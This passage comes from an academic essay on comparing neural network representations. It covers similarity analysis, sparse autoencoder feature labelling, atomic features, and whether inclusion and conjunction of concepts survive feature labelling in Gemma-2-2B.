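Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing distances between points instead of matching dimensions, first in a conference paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), and then in a journal article in 2000. If closeness captures content, as Churchland held, then points in two spaces represent the same thing when they stand at the same distances from the other points in their spaces. To compare two networks, a researcher gives both the same $m$ inputs, records their activations, and calculates the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network. This gives $m(m-1)/2$ distances per network,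 and the researcher correlates the two lists. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole space leaves its distances unchanged, and rescaling it does not affect the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, to imitate species with different sense organs. The "real" encoding gave the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths as decimals, the binary encoding turned these into 96 ones and zeros, and the Gaussian encoding spread each intensity over five inputs. The sequential encoding gave only the three digits of the sample's place in a list sorted by colour. For each encoding they trained five networks, starting from different random weights. They measured the distances in each network's hidden layer, which had three neurons and sat between input and output.

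Networks with the same encoding were very alike, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and their correlations with networks trained on the sequential encoding were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both the real and the sequential encoding. Their correlations with the distances between the raw inputs averaged only 0.232 and 0.333, so the networks did not just copy the arrangement of the inputs.

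This is good evidence that the number of neurons need not matter. The evidence about different "sense organs" is weaker. Distances between samples in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, so the trained networks' agreement is unsurprising. In the second experiment, networks trained on the real and sequential encodings had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. All the networks also learned to separate the same five colours, which tends to push samples of one colour together in any network.

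Fodor and Lepore replied that the method compares the wrong spaces. The dimensions of an activation space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of Churchland's semantic space are properties such as the width of a nose. Similar patterns of neural activity might differ in content, and nobody had argued that they don't. The dispute depends on the difference between a representation's vehicle and its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that what a model represents and which of its internal parts do the representing are separate questions.

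This objection seems right but incomplete. A high correlation shows that two networks arrange the samples alike, but the arrangement is about colour only because the researchers label each point with the sample that produced it. The interpretation therefore depends partly on the connection to the world that atomists emphasise. Goldstone and Rogosky wrote an algorithm that can pair concepts without this connection, using only the similarities within each system. It found correct pairings in their simulations, but combining internal similarities with outside information worked much better than using either alone.

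Another of Fodor and Lepore's objections is less convincing. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock may well differ, even though they match on every shared dimension. That is a problem for methods that compare only the shared dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell's distances include every dimension, so the odd belief would change the distance between rocks and turtles and lower the correlation.

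### Representational similarity analysis

The modern form of this method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which researchers use to compare brains, networks and people's judgements. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) connects RSA with work from 1970 on "second-order isomorphism", a match between the relations among representations rather than between the representations themselves. As the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains, the researcher records how much a system's responses to each pair of stimuli differ in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. Correlating two systems' matrices gives a score for how similar the systems are.

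Suppose three networks see the same photographs of a cat, a dog and a penguin. Network A has two neurons, and its activations are (0, 0) for the cat, (0, 3) for the dog and (4, 0) for the penguin. Network B has three neurons, with activations (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (9, 1, 1). Network C has two, with activations (0, 0), (4, 3) and (4, 0). The distances are:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
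|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| cat and penguin | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| dog and penguin | 5 | 10 | 3 |

B's distances are twice A's, so the two sets have a correlation of 1, although the systems have different numbers of neurons and share no activation vectors. The correlation between A's and C's distances is −1, even though these systems have the same number of neurons and identical activations for the cat and the penguin. Real studies use many more items, because three distances can easily be strongly correlated by chance.

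The score also depends on how the researcher measures distance. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) gives a toy table of how often "dog", "cat" and "bird" occur near "paws", "bark" and "wing". The counts are (50, 77, 3) for "dog", (48, 4, 2) for "cat" and (0, 10, 47) for "bird". In straight-line distance, "cat" is closer to "bird" (66) than to "dog" (73), because "dog" occurs so often with "bark". By cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way, "cat" is much closer to "dog" (0.61) than to "bird" (0.06).

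Grindrod and colleagues use word vectors to answer the holist's worry about communication. When they added text to the collections used to build two models, the words' positions changed. They argue that only changes in relative distance matter for communication, and that words used frequently and consistently resist such changes. If so, a language can be holistic without every new sentence disrupting every meaning.

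Recent language models share a good deal of similarity structure with one another and with people. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 67 open models to name everyday objects from their definitions. Models that got more than 70% right had similar structures, while those below 50% differed from one another. Models whose structure was closer to that of the large model LLaMA3-70B tended to do better on tests of understanding and reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.83). This does not show that training guarantees convergence.

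Xu and colleagues also compared LLaMA3-70B with people. Its similarity scores for word pairs had a rank correlation of 0.776 with people's ratings, against 0.464 for an older set of word vectors. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's similarity scores predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Earlier results were more mixed, and Muttenthaler and colleagues cite findings that image classifiers that performed better often matched human judgements of similarity less well.

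A high RSA score can also mislead researchers about the mechanisms inside complex systems, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed. For example, suppose every cat and dog in a set of photographs is indoors and every penguin is on snow. A network that responds to animals and one that responds to backgrounds could then produce much the same table of distances.

### Why similarity is not implication

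Even a perfect match in similarity would not show that a labelling preserves inference. Cats and dogs are alike in many ways, so their representations will usually lie close together, but being a cat rules out being a dog. A penguin's representation may lie far from those of most other birds, but a penguin is still a bird. Fodor and Lepore observe that although a dog resembles a cat, calling it a cat would not be even approximately true. They add that a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very like the same landscape without one, but very different conclusions follow from the two.

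Distance is also symmetric, so a table of distances cannot record which of two concepts implies the other. For example, "penguin" implies "bird" and not the reverse, but the distance between them is the same in both directions.

A small example shows how widely similarity and implication can diverge. Suppose a network has two neurons, labelled "penguin" and "bird", and receives three photographs. The table lists its activations, then those of two altered versions.

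| Photograph | Original | Second neuron flipped | Second neuron × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguin | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| sparrow | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 10) |
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the original network, "bird" is active whenever "penguin" is, so the inference from "penguin" to "bird" passes the inclusion test. Flipping the second neuron, labelled "bird", reflects the space and leaves every distance unchanged, so RSA gives a perfect score of 1. But that neuron now fires only on the cat, and the inference fails. The neuron still carries the information about birds, and "not a bird" would be an accurate new label, but the RSA score doesn't show that the label needs changing.

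Multiplying the second neuron's activation by ten, by contrast, doesn't change which neurons fire on which photographs, so the inference from "penguin" to "bird" still holds, but the correlation between the two sets of distances falls to about 0.5. A researcher who wants to rely on that inference therefore has to test it directly, whatever the similarity score.

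## One concept for each feature, one feature for each concept

To test whether "penguin" implies "bird" in a network, a researcher needs to know which features represent penguins and birds. This would be easiest if features and concepts matched one-to-one. Real feature dictionaries are far from this, and researchers disagree about whether the problem is with current sparse autoencoders or with the idea of a one-to-one match.

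### How features get their labels

Researchers assign labels in two main ways. One starts with a fixed list of concepts, and images in which software has marked where each concept appears. As Räz explains, network dissection finds the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly and compares them with the marked regions. It then labels the neuron with the concept whose regions match best.

The other way is to have a language model describe what the activating inputs share, which needs no list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gave the model texts that activated the feature to different degrees, so the description had to fit weak activations as well as strong ones.

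A label is a hypothesis about when a feature fires, so researchers can score it on new inputs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. In this kind of test, a language model reads the label and judges which texts activated the feature. Guessing would score about 0.5. For SAEs with about 32,000 features, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

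Another common score, F1, measures how well two sets agree, such as the inputs that activate a "cat" feature and the inputs that show cats. Precision is the share of the activating inputs that show cats. Recall is the share of the cats that activate the feature. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a feature fires on 90 of 100 cats and on 30 other animals, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.82. Low precision or low recall reduces F1, so a feature that fires on every animal scores poorly unless nearly all of the animals are cats.

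### What examples leave open

Räz has two objections to labelling neurons this way. The first is that the best match on a fixed list of labels may still be wrong. Räz compares this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. The second objection is that people who inspect the regions themselves aren't limited to a list, but they still can't tell whether the "airplane" neuron detects airplanes or shiny barred tubes.

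Scores can't distinguish the two labels if every shiny barred tube in the test photographs belongs to an airplane, because both labels then make the same predictions. Quine made a similar point about translation. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist can't tell from this whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", because the two always occur together.

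A researcher could test whether the feature responds to airplanes or to tubes by showing the network a matte airplane or a shiny barred water tank. Räz recommends synthetic datasets for this reason, and also recommends combining several methods. But for any finite set of images, some other pair of descriptions will always agree on every image. That matters little if the two descriptions differ only in bizarre cases, but "tube" and "airplane" differ in ordinary ones, since any factory contains tubes that aren't airplanes.

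### Detection, separation and approximation

Even if everyone agreed on what a concept covers, a feature could match it in several ways. Zhang and colleagues define three, each of which can apply to a single feature or to a group of features that must all fire together.

- A group *detects* a concept if it fires on every instance, apart from exceptions with zero probability.
- It *separates* the concept if it also fails to fire on everything else in the data.
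- It *approximates* the concept if its region fits the concept's across the whole activation space, including points that no input in the data produces. The total error, weighted by a chosen probability distribution, must be at most some number ε.

Detection alone is easy, because a feature that fires on everything detects every concept. Separation is harder, but whether a feature achieves it depends on the data. If the data contains only cats and dogs, a feature that fires on all the cats and none of the dogs separates "cat", even if it would also fire on foxes. Under approximation, firing on foxes is an error if the chosen distribution gives weight to the part of the space where foxes would lie.

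Whether separation is possible depends on how the activation vectors lie in space. Imagine them as dots on a sheet of paper, with red dots for cats and blue dots for everything else. A feature of a ReLU SAE is then a straight line across the sheet, and it fires on one side of the line. Write $C$ for the red dots and $D$ for the blue ones. The convex hull of a set of dots, $\mathrm{Conv}$, is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and a bar over a set means that its edge counts as part of it. Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature can separate the concept exactly when

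$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing .$$

In other words, a rubber band around the cats and another around everything else must not overlap or touch. A finite group of features can do it exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing .$$

A group of features can pick out the cats by firing together only if a rubber band stretched around the cats has no other dot inside it. Suppose the cats sit in the middle of the sheet with dogs all around them. A band around the dogs would also enclose the cats, so no single line can separate the two, but several lines can fence the cats in, each cutting off some of the dogs. Now suppose the cats form a ring around one dog. Any band around the cats encloses the dog, so features that all fire for every cat must also all fire for the dog.

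A concept's region can be approximated arbitrarily closely only if it is convex, with no dents or holes, ignoring differences that have zero probability. Each extra feature adds a straight edge to the approximation, which can then fit more closely, just as a polygon with more sides can fit a circle more closely. For a smoothly rounded region in $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is at least 2, the bound on the error with $m$ features shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling the number of features therefore cuts the bound by 75% in two dimensions, but by only about 7% in 21 dimensions.

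These theorems establish which features could exist, but they don't predict which ones training will find, and they apply only to ReLU SAEs. A Top-K feature is inactive wherever enough other features have larger values, so the region where it is active can be non-convex and split into several pieces. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on 15 concepts, made up of ten image classes and five levels of star rating for reviews. Among ReLU features, a group gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. Across both kinds of SAE, however, a single Top-K feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15.

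A feature that looks polysemantic by itself may therefore be doing useful work as one side of a fence. Groups also allow far more concepts than single features do. If each concept needs its own set of at most $k$ features from a dictionary of $d$, the number of concepts is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{d}{j} .$$

If each concept corresponds to a single feature, 100 features can represent at most 100 concepts. Allowing concepts to correspond to pairs of features as well adds 4,950 possibilities, which raises the limit to 5,050. The actual number may be lower, because many pairs may never fire together and different pairs may fire on the same inputs. Still, combinations explain how a network could represent many more concepts than it has features, and why labeling each feature could miss most of them.

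### The first-letter test

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often single features match single concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They used the first letters of words as concepts because these have no vague boundaries. Their inputs were 168,964 tokens (words and word fragments) made only of English letters. A linear probe could predict the first letter from the model's activations with an accuracy of 0.958, so the activations contained that information.

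They examined 36 SAEs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. For each SAE and each letter, they chose, among the features that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. They counted this feature as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with the letter.

Only 5% of the 936 pairs of SAE and letter passed. In another 55%, the feature fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens but also on many others, typically covering 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter did. In most of the remaining pairs, the feature covered a second letter too, or no suitable feature existed. The match rate was still 5% when Zhang and colleagues chose the feature with the highest F1 instead of the most specific one.

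Most of the features responded to roughly "the letter near the start". The feature for b, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens were much more likely than other tokens to have the letter second. Even this description is loose. Zhang and colleagues tried four simple descriptions of these overbroad features, plus a rule that a language model wrote for each feature, and none had a typical F1 above 0.65 across the whole vocabulary.

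The usual way of scoring labels hid the problem. A rule for the b feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, which the language model had not seen when it wrote the rule, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out score favours labels that are too broad, because the sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of matching the groups' true proportions.

The effect can be large. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary, and its label fits all 1,000 but also a tenth of the others. In a sample of 100 activating tokens and 100 others, the label fits about 10 of the others, so its F1 is about 0.95. Across the whole vocabulary, it fits 9,900 tokens that don't activate the feature, so its F1 is about 0.17. Paulo and Belrose's test has the same weakness because it uses 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts.

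Going from a label back to its feature was also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that a rule accepts, treated them as a new concept and looked for that concept's feature. They recovered the original feature in 26% of cases when they chose the most specific feature that covered the concept, and in 66% when they chose the feature with the highest F1. Anyone who reports this test should therefore say how they chose the feature.

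### Dictionaries that disagree

A concept that has its own feature in one SAE may be divided among several features in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which one feature fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. The label "base64" fits the three features together but none of them alone. Sometimes the general feature remains but fails to fire in some cases that more specific features now cover, which is called absorption.

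Larger dictionaries subdivide the features of smaller ones and also capture information the smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, that SAE had lacked the feature's information; if it made them worse, the same information was now represented twice. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. Adding such features tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstructions.

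Features in large dictionaries may also have parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one, so it decomposed features instead of activations. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts whose labels included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E. To check such labels, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick out the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the feature directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

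The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights is arbitrary, so a network's true features should not depend on it. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

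Some of these unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss features that are easy to name.

How much SAEs disagree depends on how researchers train them. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between Top-K ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs found that they shared more than 90% of their features. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

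Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a close counterpart in another run. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many had a counterpart in nearly every run, and a smaller group had one in almost none.

The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and silencing four times as many of them damaged the model's predictions much less. They also tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments, while stable features more often responded to phrases and groups of related meanings.

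Still, the unstable features were not just noise, because together they spanned much the same region of the activation space in each run, even though their individual directions changed. Two people can likewise describe positions in the same field using different axes, one with north and east and the other with north-east and north-west. If this is what happens in SAEs, a label for the whole region might be stable even though a label for any one direction is not.

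### Curved concepts

Some concepts may not suit single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary gradually, such as ages, temperatures and colours. The activation vectors lay along smooth curved shapes called manifolds. The vectors for the days of the week formed a loop, since Sunday leads back to Monday. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation vector from the "Wednesday" region towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

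An SAE has only straight directions, so it covers a curved shape with many features, each active on part of it, much as flat tiles can cover a dome. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some features that carried information about the decade and others that tracked the last digit and so fired every ten years. Someone who saw only a few of the years that activate a last-digit feature might think it represents wars or elections before noticing the shared digit.

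Different sets of tiles can cover the same dome equally well, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason different seeds give different features. They recommend labelling groups of features instead of single ones. They found several such groups by looking for features that fire together more or less often than expected by chance. They consider this a workaround, because many features belong partly to more than one group.

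### Features without a word

Even a stable feature may have no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that people and machines share some concepts but each also has concepts the other lacks. They proposed inventing words for the unshared concepts and training a language model to use them. Zhang and colleagues say their method can suggest candidates for new words, which are sets of inputs that a group of features picks out but no human label covers.

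They placed about 270,000 features from their 36 SAEs in a single ordering. Of these, 89% matched no letter, longer prefix or simple property such as an initial capital. This isn't surprising, since many features presumably respond to a token's meaning rather than its spelling. It is more telling that only 26% of a random sample had a rule that passed a test on held-out tokens, although a language model could write a rule for 79%. The remaining features may represent concepts that people lack or may have no coherent meaning, and the lack of a passing rule doesn't show which.

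A new word for such a feature would be a label without an inferential role, because nobody would know what the word implies until someone had studied how the network uses the feature.

### Smith's case against a catalogue

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that the hope for a complete catalogue of features rests on a mistaken view of networks. On this view, everything a network computes with is a direction in its activation space, and each direction has a single meaning that people can grasp. A long enough list of directions would then describe the whole network, and safety researchers could search it for anything dangerous. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but doubted that they represent everything this way and that each direction has one simple meaning.

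It is unclear which concepts are simple. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of all the breeds. If "greyhound" gets its own feature as well, it is hard to say where to stop. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for every input in the data would reconstruct the activations very well without explaining anything.

Suppose a network represents circles, squares and triangles that are red, green or blue. Six features are enough, three for the colours and three for the shapes, but a dictionary with room for nine could have a separate feature for each combination, such as "blue square". Leask and colleagues, who credit the example to Smith, explain that training would favour the nine combined features because it rewards having fewer active features, and each input would need only one instead of two. The nine labels would all be accurate, but the dictionary would have no "blue"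 feature, so nothing in it could represent the conclusion of the inference from "blue square" to "blue".

Other features may be hard to label because they have nothing to do with the input. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter of the repetitions it has done. The counter has an exact function, but it need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network contains a similar feature, a researcher who looks at the inputs that activate it will struggle to work out what it does.

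Smith also borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use, arguing that a feature's meaning depends on its role in the network. In a small language model, Smith found features that signalled whether a noun was singular or plural in certain sentences, but the inputs that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested a narrower meaning. Since a feature's role can vary with context, Smith argued, it may be impossible to give it a single label for all contexts.

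Finally, a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly, a point Smith took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program searches 200 moves ahead and chooses one move over another. It must have some variable that records the choice, but it may have none for the reasons. Similarly, a network might pursue a goal without having a feature for it, in which case even a complete catalogue of its features would omit the goal.

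These arguments are about different problems. The coloured shapes illustrate a problem with how researchers train SAEs, which they might solve by choosing a better size and sparsity. The loop counter illustrates a problem with labelling features by the inputs that activate them, and interventions could help with it. The chess program illustrates a problem with the catalogue itself, which a better SAE would not solve.

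In a later review, Smith thought the essay should have said outright that the strong view was wrong. Smith's decisive objection was an infinite regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith found it more defensible to say that directions are a network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, but was sceptical of that too. The regress refutes the idea that features explain understanding, but a researcher can use a label to predict what a network will do without accepting that idea.

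### The case for atomic features

Some researchers still look for a definite list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed dictionary, which they call atomic features. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe the vectors exactly while using fewer features per input. A dictionary of the same size that also needs at most $K$ features per input must be the same dictionary. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features per input.

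Peng and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree by itself, this person would need the new word plus another that means "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical as soon as the person has to describe one without the other.

This theorem doesn't apply to Smith's coloured shapes, because it requires inputs that combine any $K$ of the features at many different strengths, and no plain shape is both red and blue. Many human concepts exclude each other in the same way, so the requirement is hard to meet.

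According to a second theorem, which has different conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features will still find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries will find more. This can be tested by comparing SAEs of different sizes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had close matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that picks the directions along which data vary most, this overlap never exceeded 15%.

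The theory also treats splitting as a temporary stage as SAEs get larger. Suppose a network has atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for one feature will learn a general pet feature. With room for two, it will do best with "dog plus pet" and "cat plus pet", without a separate pet feature. With room for three, it can learn all three atomic features, including "pet".

Peng and colleagues saw this happen with first letters. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature fired on 96% of the "ab" cases and on most other cases starting with "a". With 2,048 features, several prefixes had their own features, and the most general feature fired on only 24% of the "ab" cases. With 131,072 features, a general feature fired on 95% of them. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more active features per input, so splitting may come mainly from limiting the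 number of active features too strictly.

This is a serious reply to the evidence from splitting, and it suggests that some of the mismatches in Gemma might disappear with larger dictionaries. Allowing more active features per token is unlikely to be enough, because Zhang and colleagues still found few matches in Top-K SAEs with anywhere from 20 to 640 active features per token. The two studies also used different thresholds for counting a feature as active. For each concept, Peng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1, while Zhang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. If the b feature fires only weakly on "getBean", a higher threshold would remove the error. Running both tests on the same SAEs would show how much the choice of threshold matters.

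The evidence for atomic features so far comes from two embedding models, and it is weaker between models than within them. The largest SAEs for the two models had about 11,000 closely matching features out of 131,072, or roughly 8%. A stable feature also doesn't have to match a human concept. For example, a direction could reappear in every SAE but represent "the letter near the start".

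## Whether inclusion and conjunction survive the labelling

Many human concepts include others, as "animal" includes "cat". Concepts also combine, so anything that is both red and square is a red square. Matching features to concepts one at a time doesn't test either relation. Testing them requires placing human concepts and SAE features in a single ordering, which Zhang and colleagues did using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics.

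### Two maps and a lattice

Formal concept analysis starts with a table of objects and their attributes. Here the objects are inputs and the attributes are SAE features. The table below describes an imaginary SAE with four features. The inputs are photographs, and a dot means that the feature is active on that photograph.

| Photograph | "Animal" | "Four-legged" | "Furry" | "Winged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
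| cat | • | • | • | |
| dog | • | • | • | |
| lizard | • | • | | |
| sparrow | • | | | • |
| table | | • | | |

A map $f$ takes a set of inputs to the features that are active on all of them. It sends the cat and the sparrow to "animal", the only feature they share. A second map, $g$, takes a set of features to the inputs that activate all of them, so it sends "animal" and "four-legged" to the cat, the dog and the lizard. For any set of inputs $A$ and any set of features $M$,

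$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A),$$

because both sides mean that every input in $A$ activates every feature in $M$.

Applying $f$ and then $g$ to a set gives its closure, the smallest set containing it that the features can pick out. The closure of $\{\text{cat}\}$ is $\{\text{cat}, \text{dog}\}$, since no feature here separates them. A set that equals its own closure is an extent, and the features its members share are its intent. Together, the extent and intent make a formal concept. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, contrasts this definition with ones that treat a concept only as a set of objects.

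The table has seven formal concepts, which form a lattice when ordered by the inclusion of their extents. Any two have a meet (the largest formal concept inside both) and a join (the smallest that contains both). The meet of "animal" and "four-legged" contains the cat, the dog and the lizard, so "four-legged animal" has a place in the lattice although the SAE has no feature for it.

Closure always preserves inclusion. If a set $C_1$ lies inside $C_2$, every feature active on all of $C_2$ is also active on all of $C_1$. An input in the closure of $C_1$ must activate all of these features, and possibly others, so it is also in the closure of $C_2$. This argument doesn't depend on what the features respond to, and would hold even for a table filled in at random.

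Exact closure is also nearly uninformative on real data. Hardly any feature fires on all of the thousands of tokens that start with s. If none does, $f$ returns no features, every input trivially activates all of them, and the closure of "starts with s" is the entire dataset. It contains "starts with st" only because it contains every input. When Zhang and colleagues used exact closure, the larger concept had no usable place in the lattice in 96% of their nested pairs.

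### Mapping 1,628 concepts

They therefore relaxed the requirement. They used the same vocabulary of English-letter tokens and the same 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B in which only 5% of first letters had a matching feature. Most of the 1,628 concepts concerned spelling, such as "starts with s", "starts with st" or "has a leading space". The others came from 16 handwritten lists of English words, such as weekdays, months and colours, and from groups such as "time" that combined several lists.

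Zhang and colleagues assigned each concept the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. If no feature did, or if the most specific one fired on more than half of all tokens, they assigned none. They counted one feature as inside another if at least 70% of the tokens that activated the first also activated the second. They chose the features using 80% of the tokens and computed their results on the other 20%.

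They used a single feature because the overlap of several features loses too much of the concept. Suppose a concept has five tokens. One feature fires on all five, a second misses the first token, and a third misses the last. Each covers at least 80% of the concept, but all three fire together on only 60% of it. With many features, these losses add up. When Zhang and colleagues took the overlap of all the features that covered a letter, the overlap no longer contained the letter itself in 84% of cases for Top-K SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs.

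The concepts included 1,614 pairs in which one lay inside the other, giving 58,104 tests across the 36 SAEs. A pair is properly nested if the smaller concept's feature lies inside the larger one's and not the reverse. It is merged if both concepts have the same feature, and not nested if neither feature lies inside the other. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the smaller concept with an equally sized random subset of the larger one.

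| Pair (% of cases) | Properly nested | Merged | Not nested | Larger concept has no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix in letter ("st" in "s") | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Control: random subset of the letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list in group (weekdays in "time") | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Control: random subset of the group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| All 58,104 pairs | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

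In the few remaining cases the order was reversed. The controls show that the failures to nest are real. A random subset of the s words shares only the s, so it usually merges with the letter. Prefixes end up elsewhere about twenty times as often, so something else their tokens share must contribute to the difference.

The 0.8% needs careful interpretation because 68% of the pairs consist of a three-letter prefix inside a two-letter one, such as "str" in "st". Word lists were properly nested more often, but they also failed to nest more often, and that result comes from only 11 pairs of list and group. The study therefore provides much more evidence about spelling than about meaning.

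The total also depends on whether two concepts may share a feature. A homomorphism allows this but an embedding doesn't, because a shared feature doesn't distinguish the concepts. Counting merged pairs as preserved raises the total from 0.8% to 40%.

The smaller concept's tokens usually activated the larger concept's feature. Where the larger concept had a feature, the smaller concept lay inside it in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of pair. So if a token starts with "st", we can usually infer that the "s" feature will fire, but the inference from one feature to another fails.

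### Why "tw" ends up under w

The prefix "tw" shows how this happens. In one Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features, the feature for t fired on 10,347 of the tokens used to choose features, and the feature for w fired on 5,138. Each feature means roughly that its letter is near the start of the token, so a token such as "twelve" fits both. The rule picks the more specific feature, the one for w. Only 6% of the tokens that activate the w feature also activate the t feature, so "tw" is placed under w and not under t.

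Across the SAEs, 96% of prefixes lay inside the feature for their first letter, and 44% lay inside the feature for their second. In the human spelling tree, "tw" has one parent, t, but in the SAE it has two, t and w. The prefix "wa" instead merges with w, because the feature for w is also the most specific one that covers "wa". In a larger SAE, "sw" has its own feature, and 72% of that feature's tokens also activate the feature for s, so the pair is properly nested.

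Part of the failure therefore comes from allowing each concept only one feature. A map that sent "tw" to both features would keep the inference to "t near the start". Choosing the single feature with the best F1 makes the failure worse. Zhang and colleagues found that this feature typically covered only 15% of a prefix and was unrelated to the letter's feature in 78% to 89% of cases.

Weekdays and months had their own features, but these mostly lay outside the feature for "time". However, separate concepts rarely shared a feature in the SAEs. Two different letters did so in 0.3% of cases, and two different word lists in 1.1%.

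### Conjunctions

If "starts with s" and "has a leading space" each have a feature, a token with both properties should activate both. Zhang and colleagues first looked for a single feature that matched the overlap. The feature assigned to the combined concept matched it in at most 4% of cases. For every kind of combination, a single feature had an F1 above 0.7 in at most 0.3% of cases.

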